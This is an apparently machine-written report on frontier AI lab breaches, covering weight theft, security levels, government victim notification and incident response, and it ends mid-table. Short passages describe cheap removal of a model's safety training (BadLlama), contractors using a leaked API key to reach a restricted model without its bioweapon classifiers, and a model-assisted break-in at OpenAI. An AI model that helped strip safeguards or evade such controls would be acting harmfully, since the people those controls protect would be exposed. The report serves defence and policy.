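# Who should be told when a frontier AI lab is hacked: confidential government reporting and public disclosure

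## What can be stolen from an AI lab and who might be told

Frontier AI labs are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their most valuable property is a set of computer files, which an intruder who reaches the right part of the network can copy. A lab that finds such an intruder has to decide who else to tell. It can make a confidential report to a government body, which by law either cannot publish the report or can do so only within limits. It can make a public disclosure, which anyone can read. It can also do neither, or do one first and the other later. A government that hears of the theft then has its own choices to make, such as whom to warn and whether to blame another state. The lab's and the government's choices both depend largely on what the intruder took.

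### What a thief could carry off

An AI model converts text into numbers and combines them with billions or trillions of stored numbers, called **model weights**, to predict the next piece of text. The program that organises this calculation is fairly short, and the weights make the difference between a model that can find flaws in an operating system and one that can't write a clean paragraph. A lab produces the weights by training, which means running the model over enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to improve the predictions. Training takes thousands of chips and months of work, but the finished weights can be copied like any other file.

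Labs mostly don't publish the size of their models, but one with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive from an ordinary shop. An attacker could copy it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in under half an hour. If the lab limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte a second, the same copy would take 23 days, giving the lab more time to notice. Security specialists call copying data out of a victim's systems **exfiltration**, and limits on outgoing traffic are a standard defence against it.

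**Research secrets**, the other target, are unpublished methods, code and results that would help a rival build a comparable model. They are harder to use than weights because the thief still needs chips and engineers, but a good training method can also improve later models. Some of the labs' discoveries are dangerous even in the hands of a spy who doesn't have the model that produced them. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

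When a thief takes a shop's customer records, banks issue new cards, customers change their passwords, and the records slowly lose their value. Nothing similar can be done about stolen model weights, because whoever holds them can run the model without its developer, copy it and pass it on. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, on the message board 4chan. Copies kept circulating after Meta sent takedown requests. The people at risk are also harder to notify. In a shop's data breach, they are mostly the customers in the records, and the shop has their addresses. A stolen model endangers anyone the thief uses it against, and most of those people have never dealt with the lab.

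A thief can also escape a model's safeguards. Some are in the weights themselves, because the lab has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training can undo this cheaply. Gade, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The other safeguards stay at the lab, and include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers), logs, and staff who can close an account. According to a security researcher's blog post, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's public model in the summer of 2026, Fable 5, had the same weights as its invitation-only model, Mythos 5, and differed in having broader classifiers around it. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have had the restricted model.

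A model of that size needs expensive data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, so stolen weights are worth more to a state or a large company than to an individual with a laptop. They also lose value within months as newer models overtake them. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers (distillation).

### How well the labs can keep a thief out

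*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual scale for rating how well a lab protects its model weights. It was published by RAND, a US research institute with long ties to national security work. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker the lab can probably stop from stealing its weights, whether over the network or by physical break-in.

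| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a standard operation | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
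| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal noted that the newspaper's sources for the rating were two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

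Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can easily miss a control that a company has good reason not to advertise, but it mainly affects whether Anthropic is rated at SL3 or slightly below. Anthropic's own August Risk Report agrees with the reviewers about whether the company could stop a determined state. ASL-3, the security standard it applies to its strongest models, covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to rud.is's summary, the standard excludes state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer has that level of protection. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 does include insiders, so "just below" looks about right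 even by the company's own description.

The same Risk Report lists ten controls around the weights, including limits on outgoing traffic, a rule that two people must approve access, and hardware security keys. Anthropic has blacked out its caveats on six of the ten. It expects protecting the weights to get harder, because new data centres add places to attack and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it closes the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities.

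Attacks are also getting easier. In September 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) notes that they did this as part of a bug-hunting programme. Breaking in falls far short of stealing model weights. But RAND's headcounts date from 2024, and if three people with a good model can now do what once took ten, a lab that doesn't improve its defences moves down the scale.

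Labs are trying to close some of the gap to SL5, partly by hiring from US intelligence, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The obstacle is that the measures Rosen lists could slow the development of models, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Rosen also wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks that labs could do much more and that the law should require it. For now, labs have to plan for thefts they fail to prevent.

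The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case has come to light in the year since. But weights could have been stolen without the public knowing. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft, or it may have told only a government or nobody.

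### Who could be told, and what they could do with the news

A national **security agency**, such as the NSA in the United States or the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain, probably has the most to add. It can compare the intruder's tools and servers with those from other break-ins, and it sometimes knows from its own spying who gave the order. For that it needs technical detail, and early. **Police** have different powers. They can get court orders for accounts and servers, seize equipment and arrest people, which matters most when the thief is an employee or a criminal within reach. (The FBI is both a police force and a counter-espionage service, so in the United States one call may cover a good part of both jobs.)

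A **regulator** can find out whether the lab's security was careless, order repairs and notice when several labs make the same mistake, but it can't do much about the thief. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting to a regulator. The regulator may also be able to punish the lab, which gives the lab a motive to say as little as it can.

**Other labs** are likely targets of the same intruder. If they know which network addresses and programs the intruder used, they can search their own logs the same day. They don't need to learn what the first victim lost, which matters because they are its competitors.

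**Downstream defenders** are those outside the lab, such as software makers, hospitals, banks and utilities, who would have to protect themselves against the stolen model. They need to know what the model can do, but have little use for the intruder's addresses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic used its Mythos model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A software maker who knew that a criminal group had such a model would patch flaws in days instead of months. **Allied governments** can pass the warning to their own hospitals and labs, search networks that the first government can't see into, and join it if it decides to accuse another state.

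The last group is **the public**, which includes the lab's customers and investors as well as voters and legislators. They can take their business elsewhere or demand the security spending that Neuberger says the labs have put off, though they can't catch the intruder. But the intruder can also read any public announcement, and the lab can't take it back, whereas it can still publish a confidential report later. This is the best argument for telling a few people first, but it doesn't justify never telling the public.

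### Two cases, neither of them a theft of weights

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. In April executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting, and they also told the board. They did not tell the FBI or the public. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024 from Cade Metz's New York Times article, *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

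According to Metz's sources, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Asking whether customer information was taken makes sense for stolen records, but it is a poor test for research secrets, since a rival might have found the forum useful anyway. The belief about the hacker may well have been correct, but the company settled the question without the FBI, which could have helped to check it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, wrote to the board after the breach that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. For more than a year, nobody outside the company was in a position to join this internal disagreement.

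The other case became public much faster, and not by the lab's choice. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of an online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relayed the story, the group located the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment.

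The August Risk Report, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), gave a fuller account of what is very probably the same incident, although the method of access sounds a little different. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the classifiers that block biological-weapons questions. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or customer data.

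Those 90 minutes illustrate the difference between access and theft. The contractors were using a model on machines that Anthropic controlled, so Anthropic could shut them out. It could not have done so if they had taken the weights. Access and theft may also fall into different legal categories. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition of "critical safety incident" whose first clause covers the unauthorised exfiltration or malicious modification of weights. Contractors with a borrowed key would not fall under that clause.

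A specialist named Lindner told Fortune that if a random forum could get in, then "it's already been breached by China". That's a fair guess about how easy it was to get in, but it isn't evidence that anyone from China did, and a lab deciding whom to tell could not have treated it as evidence.

### What the lab needs to know

Both companies had only partial knowledge of four things on which every later choice depends. One is **what the intruder took**. Stolen weights put the public at risk, stolen research discussions from a forum mostly reduce the lab's lead, and a stolen access key does little harm once the lab has revoked it. Another is **who did it**. A criminal may sell a model to anyone who pays, while a foreign intelligence service will more likely keep it to itself. Police can also arrest criminals, but hardly ever foreign intelligence officers.

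The lab also has to work out **whether the intruder is still inside**. If so, any announcement will alert the intruder, who can then wipe the traces or secure access somewhere the lab hasn't looked. Another question is **who is exposed**. The lab could answer this from a customer list if records were stolen, but for weights it has only its own tests of what the model can do, and it has to start listing whom to warn before it can be sure that the weights were taken.

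## How a company learns that it has been hacked

Anthropic found out from an outside tip that contractors were using Mythos Preview. Many companies learn of intrusions from outsiders. A careful intruder uses real passwords and looks like an employee, so the first to notice may be a researcher who has seen the intruder's program on another company's network, or a spy agency that can see where the stolen files went.

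### How often outsiders bring the news

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated for victims in 2025. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, an outside organisation told it in 34%, and the attackers told it in 14%. A year earlier, victims and outside organisations were each first in 43% of cases. Attackers usually announce themselves to demand a ransom, and a spy who has copied model weights has no reason to reveal the theft. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, an outside organisation told the victim in about two-fifths of the 2025 cases.

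The median time between break-in and discovery was 14 days, up from 11. In espionage cases it was 122 days, long enough to copy the two-terabyte model from the earlier example five times, even at one megabyte a second. According to longform.social, a secondary source, Mandiant also found that the median was 25 days when an outsider told the victim about the break-in and nine days when the victim discovered it. Outsiders tend to hear about the intrusions that victims have missed, so the longer median doesn't mean that outsiders are slow. All of these figures leave out break-ins that nobody has found.

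### From an intelligence report to a phone call

A **victim notification** is a government's message telling an organisation that someone has hacked it or is trying to. In the United States, it may begin with evidence found outside the victim's network. The NSA might find a lab's training code on a server that a foreign spy service uses, or the FBI might discover, while investigating a break-in at a law firm, that the intruder's server was also connected to a lab.

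Somebody then has to work out whose network was hacked, which can be hard when the only clue is an internet address that belongs to a cloud provider. Intelligence reports also mask the names and addresses of American companies, so the FBI may have to ask the agency that wrote the report who the victim is. The *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, published in 2019 by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, found that the need to protect victims' identities had delayed some warnings.

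The next obstacle is that the information the FBI gets from other agencies is almost always classified, and an agent can't share it with a system administrator who has no security clearance. Somebody has to write a version the agent can hand over. This is called a **tear line**, after the line on a paper report where an official could tear off the part that was safe to share. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the office that oversees US spy agencies, requires the tear line to give the substance of the original without identifying sources or methods. An agency has seven days to answer a routine request for one, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. If it refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal.

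Raw threat information that identifies a specific American target must go out with an unclassified version, called a tear line. But the tear line need not include counterintelligence information or anything that a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms. A report that a foreign spy service had stolen from an AI lab could easily contain both, so the lab might receive only a sentence or two.

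The agencies also have to decide which of them will tell the victim. A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of investigating serious incidents and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims repair their systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does the department's part. The NSA works directly with defence contractors but otherwise mostly supplies the intelligence. If a model is stolen, the FBI is most likely to call, since the urgent work is to find the thief and the copies. In serious cases, the agencies are supposed to hold a conference call within four hours of identifying the incident and agree on how to approach the victim.

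At the time of the audit, an FBI unit called CyWatch rated the severity of each incident, a manager at headquarters decided whether to notify the company, and the local field office contacted it, preferably in person. Agents often then asked for the company's logs (its computers' records of connections and logins) and for permission to watch the intruder on its network. The company could refuse unless the FBI had a subpoena or other legal order.

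The FBI doesn't have to notify every hacking victim. Justice Department guidelines let investigators withhold a notification that would interfere with an investigation. The department's inspector general says the FBI's cyber policy requires agents to *consider* notifying the victim even then. According to EPIC's *FBI Victim Notification Procedures 'Unreliable' and 'Incomplete'* (2019), procedures that the privacy group obtained through a lawsuit went further and said that victims should be notified despite the interference. If agents only have to consider notification, they can decide not to warn a hacked lab.

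Much of this system dates from section 4 of the White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013). President Obama ordered agencies to promptly produce unclassified reports of threats to specific organisations, deliver them quickly to those organisations and track the reports. Critical infrastructure companies could also get classified reports and faster security clearances. The order defines critical infrastructure by the damage that its "incapacity or destruction" would do to the country. An AI lab fits this definition awkwardly, since its systems work just as well after its weights are stolen. The order also creates no enforceable right, so a lab couldn't sue under it for not being warned.

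### Faster warnings from CISA and Britain

Since late 2022, CISA has run a simpler service that warns organizations about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The criminals often spend some time preparing inside the network, and a warning at that stage can prevent the damage. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) reported more than 60 warnings in under three months. CISA sent more than 1,200 in all of 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, and the total had reached 4,300 by August 2025. CISA estimates that the warnings have saved more than $9 billion, although any such estimate depends on guesses about attacks that didn't happen.

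Most of the tips come from security researchers and companies, so there is often little to declassify. The service was also fragile because one employee, David Stern, sent all the notifications. He resigned in December 2025 after the department told him to move to another agency in Boston or leave. CISA said that the programme was continuing, but people familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that the tips depended on relationships Stern couldn't hand over. An industry source described a similar problem across the whole agency in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026), saying that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat information with after the staff cuts.

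Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sends some warnings automatically through its free Early Warning service. Organisations register their internet addresses and domain names, and the centre alerts them when these appear in feeds of malicious activity, including some feeds that companies can't buy. Because organisations register beforehand, the centre already knows who owns an address and whom to alert, which American agents have to spend time finding out. The service helps less against a state that builds new tools and rents new servers to attack a single lab, because those may not be in any feed.

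### What the inspector general found

The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General interviewed 51 FBI officials, visited six field offices, spoke to staff at the NSA and Homeland Security, and examined a database of about 20,000 notifications from late 2014 to 2017. It also heard from 14 organisations that had received FBI warnings, including technology companies, universities and public utilities.

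Seven of the 14 organisations the auditors asked said that at least one warning had come too late, or with too little detail, for them to do much about it. One company heard about an intrusion nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company had trouble finding logs that old and had to hire an outside firm. In another case the FBI contacted the wrong person. Most of the victims still thought highly of the agents, and 13 said they volunteered information to their local field office. Fourteen organisations are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the sample leaves out any victims the FBI never told, because the auditors could only ask those it had.

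The FBI couldn't count those victims either. At least 61 entries in its database dated the notification before anyone had observed the incident. Of 31 field agents interviewed, 29 didn't use the form that would have recorded a notification automatically, and five had never heard of it. The most sensitive investigations were the worst recorded because the staff who kept the database couldn't open the files. An investigation into the theft of a frontier model would very probably be that sensitive.

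Some agents left victims out of the records because a proper entry could trigger a letter telling the victim of its legal rights. One agent feared that the letter would upset a company that had agreed to let the FBI monitor its network. The FBI and the Justice Department accepted all 13 of the auditors' recommendations, which included deadlines for notifying victims and the minimum information each notification should contain.

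### The calls to the Democratic National Committee

The best-documented failure began in September 2015, when an FBI agent, Adrian Hawkins, phoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the Democratic Party's national organisation. *The Perfect Weapon* (Lipton, Sanger and Shane, 2016) reported that he wanted to tell the DNC that hackers known as "the Dukes" had broken into at least one of its computers. The switchboard sent him to the help desk, which passed him to Yared Tamene, a contractor who ran the DNC's computer systems.

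Tamene couldn't tell whether the caller was from the FBI or a prankster, he wrote in a memo quoted in The Irish Times' *How Russian hackers hijacked the US election*. He gave a fuller account under oath in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017). Hawkins had asked him to look for a certain kind of web traffic but gave him no times or internet addresses. Tamene searched the logs and found nothing. More calls followed about once a month, concerning activity that other agencies had seen three or four weeks earlier. In November Hawkins mentioned Russians. When they met in February 2016, Hawkins brought a few stapled strips of paper listing the times of suspicious connections, with the addresses blacked out. Tamene called the times "hugely helpful", but he still found nothing.

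Tamene's accounts of his efforts don't match. In the memo, as quoted by the security writer Graham Cluley, he said that he hadn't returned the agent's calls in October because he had nothing to report. He told the committee that he took the calls he was there to answer and searched harder after each one. He testified two years later, with the party's lawyers beside him, so the memo is probably more reliable about those first weeks. But a more energetic person with the same tools and the same limited information might also have found nothing.

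The FBI had also asked for secrecy, in case the hackers were reading the DNC's email, so Tamene briefed his supervisor only in person or by phone. This was sensible, but it left no written warning for anyone senior to come across. By his account, he brought in the chief operating officer and the lawyers only in April, when the FBI asked for a large set of email logs. On 28 April, the day before he delivered the logs, his team saw someone opening the password stores of several users. The team had discovered a second group, Fancy Bear, independently of the FBI's warnings. The DNC hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, whose tools showed within days that the Dukes were in the network too.

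The news was also slow to reach senior government officials. Susan Rice and Lisa Monaco, two of President Obama's senior security advisers, first learned of the break-in from the media in June 2016, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. In July, WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the DNC's emails. If someone with a budget had taken the September call seriously and hired CrowdStrike then, the DNC would probably have found the Dukes seven months sooner. It might also have been better placed to stop Fancy Bear.

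### What a lab should have ready

The easiest way for a lab to prepare is to have a named contact who has already met agents from the local FBI office, can be reached at night, and can wake the chief executive. The contact can check an unfamiliar caller by phoning the field office on its public number. The lab and the FBI also need a way to write to each other outside the lab's own email, something Tamene and Hawkins did not set up for five months. Given the turnover at CISA, a lab would be unwise to rely on knowing one official at one agency.

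The company also needs **retained logs**. FBI agents told DOJ OIG that a useful warning contains the affected internet addresses, the dates, something to search for in the logs and an unclassified tear line (the part of a classified report that can be shared). The first three are no use if the company has deleted its logs, as many do after 90 days. Mandiant found that intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that maintains hidden access to a network, stayed for an average of 393 days, so the records of how they got in had usually been deleted by the time they were discovered. For a lab, the most valuable logs record traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights, because they might show whether a copy was taken. The lab should store these logs where an intruder on those machines can't delete them.

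Employees with government security clearances, or **cleared staff**, can read more than the tear line. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, suggest that the government share more intelligence with AI developers and give them wider access to its personnel vetting. They rate such voluntary cooperation as the weakest of their four options for overall security, but it would help companies learn that they have been hacked.

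The government may withhold details even from someone at the lab who has a clearance, because the details that make a warning useful can also expose its source. Suppose the NSA knows about a theft because it can read one foreign officer's messages, and the officer mentioned the lab on 3 March. If the lab searches its records for that week while the thieves are still watching, they may work out that the officer's messages exposed them. The NSA may therefore let the FBI tell the lab only to look for unusual traffic in the spring. If a cleared security chief does learn the date, she might be unable to tell her engineers, or most of the board, why she wants that week checked, since it can be a crime to pass classified information to people without clearance.

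Unclassified warnings can also come with limits on sharing, which agencies and companies mark with a colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol. Red means that only the named recipients may see the message, and amber generally limits it to people in the receiving organisation who need it. The code is not legally binding, but a lab that ignored it could expect to be told less in future. A lab may therefore be unable to share a warning that would help its rivals. It should ask the FBI on the first call what it may repeat, and to whom.

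### When the agency knows and the lab sees nothing

An agency may have good evidence of a theft that left no trace in the lab's records. The intruder may have wiped the logs, or taken the files from a supplier whose logs the lab never sees. The agency could also be wrong, or have confused one company with another. A search that finds nothing should reassure the lab only to the extent that the search was likely to find a real intruder.

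Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say the lab thinks that a warning has an 80% chance of being right, that its search would catch a real intruder 30% of the time, and that the search raises no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance that the warning was right is

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.74

which is hardly lower than before. If the search would catch 90% of intruders, the same clean result brings the chance down to 29%. Tamene's searches were of the weaker kind. He seems to have understood this, since he told the committee that finding nothing hadn't made him less worried.

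A security official at one lab reportedly relied on even weaker evidence. The official wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China, Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024). Harris is the technology chief of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies and looked into the labs' security in coordination with the State Department. He didn't name the lab, and he had heard the story from an insider who was relaying a conversation between the official and an AI worker.

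The official's reasoning applies to some extent to a company that stole a model to sell it, since customers would see the product. It applies very little to an intelligence service, which could run the model in secret for years. A rival that stole research secrets might use them in a model that looked nothing like the original. Even a model that closely resembled the original would not prove theft, since it could have been made by distillation.

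If the lab reports that it has found nothing, the agency has to decide whether to pursue the matter. The FBI kept calling the same contractor at the DNC for months. CyberScoop reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee later judged that this "victim-driven" approach had hindered the investigation. FCW's *Senate's latest Russia report backs new rules for cyber vendors* (2020) describes the committee's recommendation that the FBI adopt a clear policy for escalating a notification. If an AI lab's first search finds nothing, the FBI could ask to see the chief executive, and ask the agency that supplied the intelligence for another date or address.

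## When silence keeps the intruder from being warned

Suppose the lab searches its logs again, with a better date from the FBI, and finds a stranger using an engineer's account. Security agencies advise against locking the account and telling everyone to change their passwords straight away, because doing so could warn the intruder. That risk is also the best reason a lab has for keeping quiet.

### How a hasty response helps the intruder

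Letting intruders learn that they have been detected is called a **tip-off**. Once tipped off, they can wipe the logs that show what they took, or switch to programs the lab doesn't know how to recognise. They can go quiet and return through another **foothold**, which is any access they keep in the network, such as a hidden program or a stolen password. If they are still copying files, they can stop being careful and copy faster.

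*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States (AA20-245A, also published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security), lists mistakes in responding to a hack. Most are mistakes a conscientious administrator might make in the first hour. Looking up the intruder's server can show the intruder that somebody has noticed it. Blocking the server barely hinders the intruder, who can cheaply rent another, and it stops the defenders from seeing the traffic. Resetting one stolen password rarely helps against someone who has several. The agencies also tell responders not to discuss the incident on the hacked network.

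They recommend copying the evidence first and then choosing measures the intruder won't notice. For example, a lab might reduce what a stolen account can reach instead of closing it.

Responders therefore try to map the whole intrusion and then close every foothold at once, in a **coordinated expulsion**. Some invented numbers show why the mapping matters. Say that an intruder has five footholds and that a quick search has a 70% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all five is

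0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

If two more weeks of watching raise the chance of finding each foothold to 90%, the chance of finding all five rises to 59%. The intruder may need only one missed foothold to plant new ones.

The agencies don't say how often a tip-off has these effects, but there are examples. In July 2015 the Russian group APT29 (the "Dukes" of the DNC case) sent out emails leading to a malicious program. A week later it deleted the program from the server it was using, probably because security researchers had been probing that server, according to *Hide and Seek*, a 2016 conference talk by Dennesen and Siedlarz of the security firm FireEye. *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014) describes intruders who shifted their working hours to match the victim's so that they could counter the defenders in real time. Some replaced all their tools and servers within two days. Essner worked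 for Mandiant, which had a commercial reason to pick dramatic cases, so the examples don't show how intruders usually behave.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, advises responders to weigh the need to observe an attacker against the need to recover quickly in its current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61, revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It warns that deliberate delay "can be dangerous" because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. The danger is particularly large for an AI lab if the intruder has reached the model weights.

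### When a copy is under way

A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte if the lab stores each weight in one byte, half the space assumed in the earlier example. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and dividing by the speed of the connection gives the copying time:

- at 100 megabits a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours
- at one gigabit a second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

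A lab that notices the slower copy when it is 10% complete has 20 hours left. If the intruder then realises what is happening and can use a gigabit connection, the lab has two hours. Mapping an intrusion takes weeks, so the lab should stop the transfer before the map is finished, even though that will probably alert the intruder and deprive the investigators of some evidence. An incomplete copy is worth much less than a complete one, because each of the model's calculations passes through all of its layers.

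The lab may be able to slow the connection instead of cutting it. At one megabit a second, the full copy would take 93 days, and the intruder might blame a network fault. But this works only if the lab controls every route out, including those through its cloud provider. An engineer who isn't sure of that should cut the connection.

In those hours, the lab is choosing between protecting the weights and preserving evidence. A press statement is barely a factor, since few companies could agree on one in two hours.

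Once a copy of the weights has left the lab, silence can no longer prevent the theft, but it may still help the investigation. If the thief has stored the file on a rented server in a friendly country, police might seize it before anyone moves it. But the thief can make a second copy as quickly as the first, so the chance of recovering the only copy shrinks within hours. If the intruder is still inside the lab's systems, silence may also help protect other things, such as its next model.

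### What the investigators hope to gain

Counterintelligence means finding out what spies are doing and thwarting it. After a break-in at a lab, it could have three aims, some better supported by evidence than others.

**Finding every foothold** is the best-supported reason for silence. Essner reported that 46% of the compromised systems in Mandiant's investigations had no malware, and that every break-in involved stolen passwords or other credentials. A lab that scanned only for malware would therefore miss many of the machines an intruder had used. Nelson and colleagues add that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on unmonitored machines.

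That happened at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, which held background files on applicants for security clearances. In March 2014 OPM learned of an intruder, whom congressional investigators later called X1. It then watched X1 for about two months with help from the FBI and the NSA, according to the Daily Herald's *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack*.

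OPM stopped waiting after X1 installed keyloggers on several database administrators' workstations (Krebs on Security, 2016, citing the investigators' report). X1 was getting close to the clearance files. CBS News quoted Jeff Wagner, an OPM security official, as saying, "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone." On 27 May, in an operation called the Big Bang, the agency reset administrators' accounts, built new accounts for affected users and took compromised systems offline.

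But a second intruder, X2, had entered on 7 May with a password stolen from a contractor. X2 stayed for nearly a year and took the background files in July and August, personnel records in December and fingerprints in early 2015, according to SecurityWeek. OPM had increased its monitoring in March but missed the malicious software that X2 installed in May.

Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House committee that investigated, told Dark Reading that OPM could have prevented the later theft if it had secured its data in March and then "pulled the plug". Expelling X1 earlier would not by itself have stopped someone with a contractor's working password, but a second login check might have. At the time, 99% of users needed only a password, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). OPM could have introduced identity cards while it was watching X1, who might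 well have taken them for a routine upgrade. A lab that keeps quiet to study one intruder should use the time to make its network harder for others to enter.

**Identifying the thief** also takes time and intact evidence. In February 2013 Mandiant published a report linking a prolific hacking group, APT1, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The report drew on technical data from more than 140 intrusions, Chinese military documents and the details the hackers had used to register internet addresses. A single lab won't have that much material, but it can preserve its own evidence for an agency that has the rest. It may lose that evidence if the intruder is warned. The day after Mandiant's report came out, according to Essner, APT1 removed tools, cleared the folders where it collected stolen files and changed registration details.

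The evidence is thinnest for **watching or misleading the thief**. Nelson and colleagues note that some organisations steer an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated system where they can observe the attacker. They advise talking to lawyers before doing this.

The best-known success is from 1986 and 1987, when Clifford Stoll, a computer manager at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, watched an intruder instead of locking him out. Stoll planted fake files about missile defence, and the intruder, who had been selling what he found to the KGB, stayed connected long enough for telephone engineers to trace the call to Hanover.

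A lab could similarly leave an old or damaged model for the intruder to steal, marked so that investigators would recognise it if it turned up later. But no lab is publicly known to have done this, and a competent thief would test the model soon after taking it. Stoll's intruder was also reading text over a slow telephone line. Letting a modern intruder keep exploring is safe only if the lab knows everything the intruder can reach, which OPM did not.

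### What hackers did after public exposure

APT1 is the best-documented case of a hacking group reacting to publicity. Mandiant published more than 3,000 technical details that other companies could use to detect the group, including internet addresses and fingerprints of its programs. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by nine graduate students, found that APT1's intrusions stopped for 33 days and remained below normal for 153. The group used the time to move to new tools and servers.

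The Chinese New Year may explain part of the pause. Mandiant findings quoted in SiliconANGLE's *China’s APT groups can’t stop hacking US* (2014) describe APT1 and a second group, APT12, as late in returning to normal after the holiday. Mandiant compared their activity with the previous three years, so the holiday alone doesn't explain a delay that lasted until July.

APT1's recognisable activity ended after the US Justice Department charged five of its members in May 2014. The students thought China had probably moved the people and the work to other units. China was also reorganising its military hacking at the time, so the effect of the charges is hard to judge.

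Other groups reacted quickly too, but the longer-term effects varied. Most of these examples come from Dennesen and Siedlarz, and the APT10 case comes from the Columbia study.

| Group | What became public | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Careto, a spying group | A researchers' blog post | Shut down its operation within about four hours |
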